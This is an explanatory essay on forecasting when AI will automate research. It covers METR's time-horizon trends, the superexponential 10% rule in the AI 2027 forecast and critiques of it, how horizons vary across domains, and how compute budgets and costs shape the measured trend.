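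The 40-hour starting point may also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google are 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Starting that much lower would add about a year and a half to the 80% dates at the faster pace, and more if, as Naam argues, real-work horizons are growing more slowly.

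## Exponential and superexponential growth

The dates above assume exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time. Doublings could instead get faster (superexponential growth) or slower (subexponential growth). Forecasters who agree on today's horizon, its current doubling time and the threshold can still predict dates years apart because they assume different growth laws.

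### How a horizon becomes infinite in 40 months

Many curves grow faster than an exponential. The one at the centre of this debate shortens each doubling by a fixed fraction. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, infinitely many doublings take:

T = D + D(1 − s) + D(1 − s)² + …

Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − s gives the same series without its first term. So T(1 − s) = T − D, which means:

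T = D ÷ s

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, T, the total time for infinitely many doublings, is 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The horizon passes every finite length before then. T doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold, so it is 40 months whether the AI starts at 12 hours or at 12 seconds.

For a threshold n doublings away, the series stops early:

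time = D × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) ÷ s

The table applies three growth laws to an AI with a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of 4 months.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (1 working year) | 41 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| 6,000 hours (3 years) | 54 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 years) | 112 months | 56 months | 31 months |
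| infinite | never | never | 40 months |

The growth law also affects how much the threshold matters. Raising it from one year to three adds about six months if the doubling time is constant and less than three months if it shrinks. The exact threshold therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects strong acceleration, but the date then depends on s, which is much harder to measure. The horizon becomes infinite after 80 months if s is 5% and after 27 months if s is 15%.

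### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The 10% rule comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), released with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

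Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45%, superexponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case, 10% more.

Lifland's median estimate of the threshold was ten years of human work, 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months, respectively, which reduces the gap between the two dates from more than two years to less than eight months.

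The full model added about four months for making such an AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released. It then shortened the remaining time to account for AI helping with research. Both forecasters' median dates fell in 2027, with Lifland's in August.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal wrote the 10% rule as an equation and found that the horizon must become infinite after D ÷ s, whatever its starting value. With the forecast's numbers, that is 45 months. For later dates, such as 2030, the equation gives a complex number instead of a length of time. A Reddit user had lowered the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035.

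The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but argues that the doubling time should depend on the length of the AI's horizon, not on the calendar date. Lowering the starting horizon should then also lengthen the first doubling. In the example above, an AI with a 6-hour horizon would be one doubling further back on the same curve. Its next doubling would take 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 months, and the infinite horizon would arrive about 4.4 months later.

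This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it requires a reason to think that doublings get easier as horizons get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic offered only brief reasons, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its thinking at the time was underdeveloped.

### The argument from an infinite horizon

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* defines inherent superexponential growth as growth that would be faster than exponential even if AI did little of the research. The best-known argument for it, which Kwa accepts, is that an AI able to do everything people can has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

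The argument depends on measuring a task's length in human time, as METR does. On that definition, an AI has an infinite horizon if it matches people at everything they can do, even though many problems may still be beyond it. If length instead meant the number of steps or some other intrinsic measure of difficulty, there would always be a harder task, and no AI would have an infinite horizon. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected similarly that a finite machine must have a finite horizon. This objection is convincing only if length measures intrinsic difficulty rather than human time.

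Even on METR's definition, an AI that outperforms people at every task length may not have an infinite horizon. An 80% horizon depends on the AI's own success rate, which could still fall as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged this in their write-up, and titotal pointed out that they were unwilling to endorse the only argument for an infinite horizon.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, the host Daniel Filan imagines a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes those people an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time would be far better at it than people are, but its 50% horizon on such tasks would be less than an hour, because METR counts only the time of successful human attempts.

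The AI Futures Project now thinks an infinite horizon is likely and describes three possibilities for an AI that is better than people at long-term planning. The AI's success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only on extremely long tasks. The horizon is finite only in the last case. The group also requires the AI to work as fast as people, so it gets more time on longer tasks.

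Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell when they have succeeded. Neither assumption is safe for research. Repeated attempts didn't help GPT-5 with some tasks, and a promising experimental result may not be found wrong until long afterwards.

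If superintelligence requires an enormous but finite horizon, exponential growth can reach it. At four months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon grows to a million working years in about nine years. The AI Futures Project suggests estimating the arrival of superintelligence by other means, such as revenue trends, and checking whether an exponential would reach the required horizon by then. This check supports superexponential growth only if the other estimate puts superintelligence less than nine years away, so the conclusion depends mostly on that estimate.

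If an AI with an infinite horizon will exist one day, however, horizons must start growing faster than exponentially before then, though this doesn't establish how long before. The AI Futures Project admits that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that day, but considers such a sudden change unlikely. If the change came only after horizons had passed ten years, it wouldn't affect the date when they reach one year.

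An early date doesn't require an infinite horizon either. Suppose that successive doublings take 4 months, 4 ÷ 1.1, 4 ÷ 1.2, 4 ÷ 1.3 and so on. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so the horizon is finite on every date. Yet the horizon still grows from 12 hours to a working year in 23 months, almost the same as the 22 months under the 10% rule. The extrapolated date for automated research depends on how quickly the next seven or eight doubling times shrink, and the infinite-horizon argument is irrelevant to that.

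### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

A different argument does concern the next few doublings. The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to need less progress than earlier ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge. But people who work on long projects repeatedly make plans, split the work into parts, notice mistakes and change direction, and someone who can do this well for a year probably needs few new skills to do it for two.

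The material released with *AI 2027* suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal counted roughly six doublings in each gap and confirmed that the claim matches the 10% rule, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. But titotal doubts that the claim holds for people, and doubts it even more for language models. An amateur can do some week-long jobs by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job usually requires years of experience. Language models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones.

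Lifland intuitively estimated how hard various jumps in task length were, then calculated how much easier each doubling would be than the last. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. His estimates therefore suggest mild acceleration at first and much stronger acceleration later, which a constant 10% can't reproduce. He expects the effect to become substantial at a horizon between weeks and months.

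A May 2025 update to the forecast tried to capture this by letting the acceleration begin later in some simulations. Growth was superexponential from the start in 25% of simulations, and titotal calculated that this share eventually rose to about 90%. titotal found the delay puzzling, because a recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for an acceleration that hasn't begun. The criticism is right about the data, but a delay does follow from the argument about skills.

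The evidence from METR's tasks doesn't yet support that argument. If doublings became steadily easier, Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve should flatten for longer tasks, but its flat region is between 2 and 30 minutes. These results don't refute Lifland either, because AI has only just reached horizons of a working week, which is the edge of the range where Lifland expects a change.

### AI that speeds up its own development

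Growth could also be superexponential because AI does more of the research that improves it, even if long tasks are not relatively easy. Lifland and Jurkovic's model applied this effect to all three growth laws, so even the "exponential" horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal called the "exponential" label misleading, and the forecasters added a clarification.

How strong this effect must be is clearest in a simple equation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a loop in which better software adds to the research effort and more effort produces better software:

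rate of improvement = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ equals β, the software improves exponentially. If λ is larger than β, each doubling is faster than the last and A becomes infinite at a finite date. With illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and an initial pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after about 17 months.

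Two assumptions behind the equation limit what it implies about the date of automation. The first is that AI already does all the research, which is the milestone forecasters are trying to date. The loop is weaker while people still do part of the work. The second is that every improvement helps with research immediately. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents A from becoming infinite at a finite date, although growth is still faster than exponential.

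This part of the April 2025 forecast also contained its most consequential error. The model interpolated the factor by which AI speeds up research, from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the factor minus 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole factor grow exponentially. Halfway along, this gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of 1.87.

titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. It implied a factor of 0.6 in 2022, as if AI assistance had then made research much slower. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this error alone moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months.

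In the May 2025 update, the new schedule for superexponential growth delayed Lifland's median by five months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed it by 13. After all the corrections, including those suggested by another reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median for the horizon-based model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of this revision came from changes to how the model handled research, and the update kept the 10% rule.

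Progress could also slow, because AI companies have been increasing their computing power and research staff at rates that Lifland considers unsustainable into the 2030s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined OpenAI's own projection of its computing power with a model in which progress depends on compute. It projected a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation did. The estimate excludes a runaway loop of software improvement, so it shows how much a compute slowdown could delay progress if AI's help with research doesn't make up for it.

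### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), replaced the April 2025 forecast and treats these influences separately. It measures progress towards an Automated Coder in effective compute instead of months. Faster research or slower spending changes how quickly effective compute grows. The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, determines how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires.

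Each doubling requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before it. Doublings get easier if d is below 1, stay equally hard if it is 1, and get harder if it is above 1. The old 10% rule corresponds to a d of 0.9, and Lifland chose a median of 0.92 for the new model.

By the same sum as before, if d is 0.92, reaching an infinite horizon requires 12.5 times as much progress as the next doubling (x ÷ 0.08). If d is 0.96, it requires 25 times as much (x ÷ 0.04). A difference of 0.04 in d, which no one could detect in the trend so far, therefore doubles the progress required.

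*AGI both does and doesn’t have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.85 to 1 in the model moves the projected date of superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034, with settings that the AI Futures Project chose to reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario. The same assumption moves the projected date of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. Kwa writes in a note for METR that there is little data for choosing the value of d.

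Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to settle the value of d, and built an alternative model that doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It estimates the share of research tasks that AI can do, assuming this share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In the model, people always do the remaining tasks, so AI never automates everything, but the median date for 99% automation is still 2032.

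That result means a forecaster can reject the disputed assumption of superexponential growth in horizons and still expect nearly complete automation within a few years. However, Kwa's model relies on other uncertain inputs instead. The date is most sensitive to how quickly new software ideas become harder to find and how much additional capability it takes to automate more tasks, and Kwa describes the chosen values as educated guesses.

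### What the data can distinguish

The two main growth laws give similar predictions until late. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, a constant 4-month doubling time gives 96 hours after a year, and the 10% rule gives 125. The confidence interval for METR's 12-hour estimate was far wider than that gap, so one equally imprecise measurement could not distinguish the two laws. After 20 months the predictions are 384 and about 1,150 hours, a threefold difference. Under the 10% rule, the horizon reaches one year less than two months later.

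Li and colleagues calculate how many observations it would take to tell a constant pace from an accelerating one. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and the average wait either stays the same or shrinks by a fixed fraction each time. For a small shrinkage s, the number of waits needed is roughly:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ÷ (−ln(1 − s))^(2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. If s is 10%, n is about 14. Fourteen doublings would take the time horizon from 12 hours to almost 100 working years. This is only a rough guide, since horizons may double more regularly than improvements arrive in the model. On the other hand, Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the initial pace and the size of any shrinkage, and forecasters know neither.

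The historical trend is ambiguous in the same way. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 models in METR's original data, and they fit almost equally well. One was a version of the *AI 2027* curve in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. It gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Choosing which data points to discount widened the range further. titotal drew six defensible curves, with dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never.

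Results since then have ruled out the fastest of these. One of titotal's curves, which used Jurkovic's median values with the original speed-up from AI research, reached a horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, but in November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week.

The milder version of the 10% rule, without any speed-up from AI research, could still be right. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, it gives an 80% horizon of about 12 hours in November 2026, while a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives about 5.4 hours. If the 50% and 80% horizons still differ by a factor of five, a working week at 50% success corresponds to roughly 8 hours at 80%, which is almost exactly halfway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale.

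The pace of the latest doublings is also consistent with both exponential and superexponential growth. METR's shorter doubling times for newer models could reflect continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster exponential around 2024. The roughly three doublings between late 2025 and November 2026 could have taken 110 days each, or 122, 110 and 99 days.

Errors in task length could also make growth appear to follow a different law. METR has timed few of the longest tasks. If it overestimates their length, steady growth will look like acceleration, while underestimates would hide a real acceleration.

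Opinions differ widely on whether growth is superexponential. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton’s Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Hilton's concerns a fit to measurements, while Lifland relies mainly on conceptual arguments and treats the measurements as weak evidence either way. Lifland's 90% also includes values of d such as 0.99, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential before horizons reach several years.

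Lifland's theory does make a prediction that doesn't depend on dates. As AI becomes better at planning and correcting mistakes, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which would flatten METR's fitted curves. Lifland said in the interview that this flattening did not seem to have started.

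## Which kinds of task the horizon is measured on

Any growth law needs a starting horizon and a pace, and both vary with the kind of work. METR's figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. AI research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, and an AI that can finish a week-long programming task may be much worse at both.

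### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks in fields from competition mathematics to computer use. METR chose benchmarks where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and where many models' scores were already public.

When a benchmark had scores for individual questions, or for groups of easy and hard ones, METR fitted its usual S-shaped curve. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For those, METR used the average steepness from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the published score. When tested on METR's own tasks, this method usually gave horizons within 25% of the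 original estimates.

The human times were often rough. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa built a small app and timed himself. For a competition paper, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
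| Visual computer use (clicking through programs and web pages) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | no comparable figure, since METR used another method | about 20 months |

Mathematics was therefore close to software in both level and pace. Computer use was far behind in level but not in pace, so it reaches every threshold late by the same amount. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. The horizon for driving grew more slowly, so its delay increases with every further doubling.

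A low horizon can have a mundane cause, such as inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the designers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures they examined. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* uses the same test to show that AI's abilities are uneven. People complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems then available completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Kwa, in a note for METR, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

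METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which gives some reassurance to anyone extending a trend. But people who build benchmarks favour tasks that are cheap to run and grade, and AI companies can train on such tasks. Benchmark builders may also favour fields where they expect progress soon. METR's sample included almost no fields with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stay behind.

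The method requires longer tasks to be harder, so some kinds of work may have no horizon to extend. Questions about videos hardly meet that condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which means very little. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. Choosing a research direction could easily be another such case, since an experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that an idea won't work.

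### Evidence on the parts of research

AI research can be divided roughly into writing code, running experiments, choosing directions and judging results. The best figures on the first two come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

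| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers give a rough time horizon. If the typical task in each band takes the geometric mean of the band's limits (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. On that estimate, the horizon doubled every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

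On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam, also working from OpenAI's data, arrives at about 12 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons diverge because the curve became flatter. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by only 37%. Lifland's theory about planning skills predicts a flattening like this.

Neither trend is reliable enough to support a date by itself. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could alter the slope without any change in the agents' ability. The 80% figures also lie far outside the range of tasks used to estimate them. Researchers tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to handle, so these success rates probably overstate how well agents would do on research as a whole.

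In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded between August and mid-October at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the October slope would imply that the horizon for monitoring was about 40 times as long as the one for inference and serving code, about the same gap as between computer use and software in 2025. Since writing inference and serving code is itself a kind of coding, even "the coding horizon" averages over very different jobs.

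Models have been graded on choosing research directions and judging results, but no time horizon has been measured for these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this sort in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That sounds bleaker than METR's own grades, which rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The grades show improvement, but two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of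 METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

One reason to expect such work to lag is that it is harder to improve through reinforcement learning, which companies have used to improve coding and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeds, so there must be a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Tests can quickly check whether a program works, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

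Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault because researchers have to judge results. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless averaged 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on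 Epoch AI's index. Models with similar general scores can evidently differ widely on the work a forecaster cares about.

### Coding alone, an average, or the slowest part

A forecaster who extends only the coding horizon usually gets the earliest date. Relying on that horizon is defensible for the Automated Coder, because its definition concerns only coding, though the company would still need an AI that can write its serving code.

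The Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the best people in research taste, so its date depends on the essential research skill that AI is slowest to acquire. In its cross-domain study, METR also expects the date of automation to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

This rule is hard to apply because it isn't obvious which abilities research requires. The horizon for using a computer through a screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, but researchers can let an AI type commands instead. Even good judgement about research directions may be partly replaceable, since a company with enough computing power could test 50 mediocre ideas instead of choosing the best one in advance. It couldn't do this if chips were scarce.

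Averages are easier to measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports results from Anthropic's published index, which weights tasks by how long they take people. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

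Such an average helps estimate how much working time AI could free, but it is a poor guide to when people become unnecessary, since it could reach 90% while people still chose every research direction. Kwa adds that halving the number of human interventions an AI needs doesn't halve the human work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex and take longer to fix.

### One threshold, two dates

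This worked comparison uses figures from METR and OpenAI. In both columns, the threshold is a 50% horizon of one working year (2,004 hours), and growth is exponential.

| | METR's mainly software tasks | Research tasks delegated at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 40 hours, 20 November 2026 | 2.2 hours, mid-October 2026 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 5 months |
| Doublings needed | 5.6 | 9.8 |
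| Date | July 2028 | November 2030 |

The gap is about 2.3 years. If the horizon on delegated tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold in September 2029, so its lower starting point and slower growth each account for about half of the gap. Raising the threshold to three years would widen the gap by only about two months.

The average of the two horizons on a logarithmic scale reaches one year in July 2029. By then the software horizon would be about nine years and the horizon for delegated research about five and a half weeks. An announcement that AI had reached a one-year research horizon would therefore understate the software horizon and overstate the horizon for delegated research.

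Part of the gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take up to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. OpenAI's estimates presumably describe its own researchers, who know the code. The two starting horizons also differ by a factor of 18, so a slowdown that large could explain the whole difference between them, though it wouldn't explain the slower pace. A year of work would then be a much harder threshold in OpenAI's hours than in METR's, and the two dates would refer to different achievements.

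Delegated tasks are also the part of research that researchers already trust agents to attempt. Choosing research directions may be slower still, but its date can't be extrapolated without a measured trend. A forecaster who adopts the slowest-part rule can therefore use November 2030 only as an estimate for the slowest part with usable data.

### Whether automated coding speeds up the rest

This comparison treats the two kinds of work as independent, and many forecasters would object to that. If AI takes over the coding in 2028, researchers can test more ideas each week, and the company can more quickly improve its models at everything else.

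Suppose progress on the slower tasks doubles in speed once software reaches its threshold in July 2028. The slower tasks would have 5.5 doublings left and, at two and a half months each, would reach theirs in September 2029, which halves the gap. A fivefold speed-up would bring the date forward to January 2029. In practice, AI would speed up progress gradually, and it has already begun to, so the five-month doubling time probably includes some of its contribution.

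There is some evidence for the objection. METR measured Anthropic's improvement on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws attention to another of METR's conclusions, that it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

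However, one would expect a faster rise on clearly defined tasks even if judgement were hardly improving. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's interviews bear more directly on the slower parts. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. If that researcher is right, the gap between coding and the rest of research will close sooner than the separate trends imply, though a few interviews aren't enough to estimate how much sooner.

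## How much computing the AI may spend on each task

Even on a single kind of task, a model's success rate, and therefore its time horizon, depends on how much work evaluators let it do. They usually limit tokens, though they can also limit attempts, hours or money. A larger budget usually helps, because the model can explore more approaches, check its work and fix mistakes. A published horizon is therefore one point on a curve that relates horizon to budget.

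### How the budget changes the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured this curve on cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. At the smaller budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, so at that rate an equal increase would take about 13 months.

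Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent used to complete each of its own cyber tasks and each of METR's software tasks. This minimum grew in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one exercise on a simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

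Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The parts of AI research that are hard to verify may also gain little from extra computing.

The token budget affects the doubling time as well as the horizon, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase that large would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A threshold five doublings away would then be reached in about 15 months instead of almost two years, even though both forecasts use the same models and tasks.

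The distortion is worse if the budget grows between measurements. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 2-hour horizon today implies one of about 20 minutes a year ago. If evaluators had tested last year's model with 2.5 million tokens and today's with 50 million, they would have seen the horizon rise from 20 minutes to 14 hours. That is a doubling every 2.2 months, faster than the trend at either fixed budget.

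If the horizon grows as the budget to the power e, the two sources of growth add up:

doublings of horizon per year = doublings from better models + e × doublings of budget per year

AISI's figures give an e of about 0.65. If token budgets quadruple each year, they would add 1.3 doublings to the horizon annually. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.3 times a year, so better models would account for only about two of those doublings. The value of e falls as a model approaches the point where more tokens stop helping.

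### The budgets METR has used

METR tries to give models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. Kwa and colleagues set token limits this high in their 2025 paper. METR now runs each task up to a limit on tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. Neither procedure sets a permanent token limit, so the budget can grow whenever a new model can use more.

For its main trend, AISI instead gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, although it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. With that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

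METR's approach suits forecasting when AI will first be able to do a job, regardless of cost. The date when companies can afford to use AI widely also depends on how that cost changes.

### Whether agents have become more expensive

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the number of tokens generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold from GPT-2 to the latest models, and the size of the models 4,000-fold. More efficient methods had offset some of this growth. Ord wanted to know the "hourly" cost of an AI agent, which is the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon's length in human time. If horizons and costs per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs rise faster than horizons, the hourly cost rises, and part of the trend in horizons comes from the extra spending.

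METR told Ord that its total spending on each model couldn't be used to answer the question, because it sometimes kept spending long after the horizon had levelled off. Ord instead used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with the amount spent. On this chart, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour where its curve levelled off. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

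Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would make AI impractically expensive when it first reached a given horizon. He noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of some OpenAI models, based on the prices of o1, an older model.

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and found no such rise. It compared the cost of each successful run with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Near each model's 50% horizon, the AI typically cost about 3% as much as the person, with no upward trend from older to newer models. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29.

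The two analyses differ so much because Ord's chart shows the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon, while the reply uses what the model actually spent. Raising GPT-5's limit above $10 mainly helps it with tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Success on those tasks raises the whole fitted curve, which also lengthens the 50% horizon of a few hours. Ord's method therefore divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one. According to the reply, this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

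The 3% figure is also biased, since models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. A stricter test in the reply requires the AI to complete a task within a set share of the human cost. Even with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months, much as it did with no limit. This is better evidence than Ord's chart because it covers more models and is based on the tokens used in each run. A rise in AI costs relative to human costs is therefore unlikely to have driven the trend after 2024, at least on METR's tasks.

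If AI always costs 3% as much as a person, its cost per task doubles whenever its horizon doubles. Ord and the reply can therefore both be right that spending per task has grown exponentially. A forecaster who assumes a fixed budget per task will get a later date than one who extrapolates either trend.

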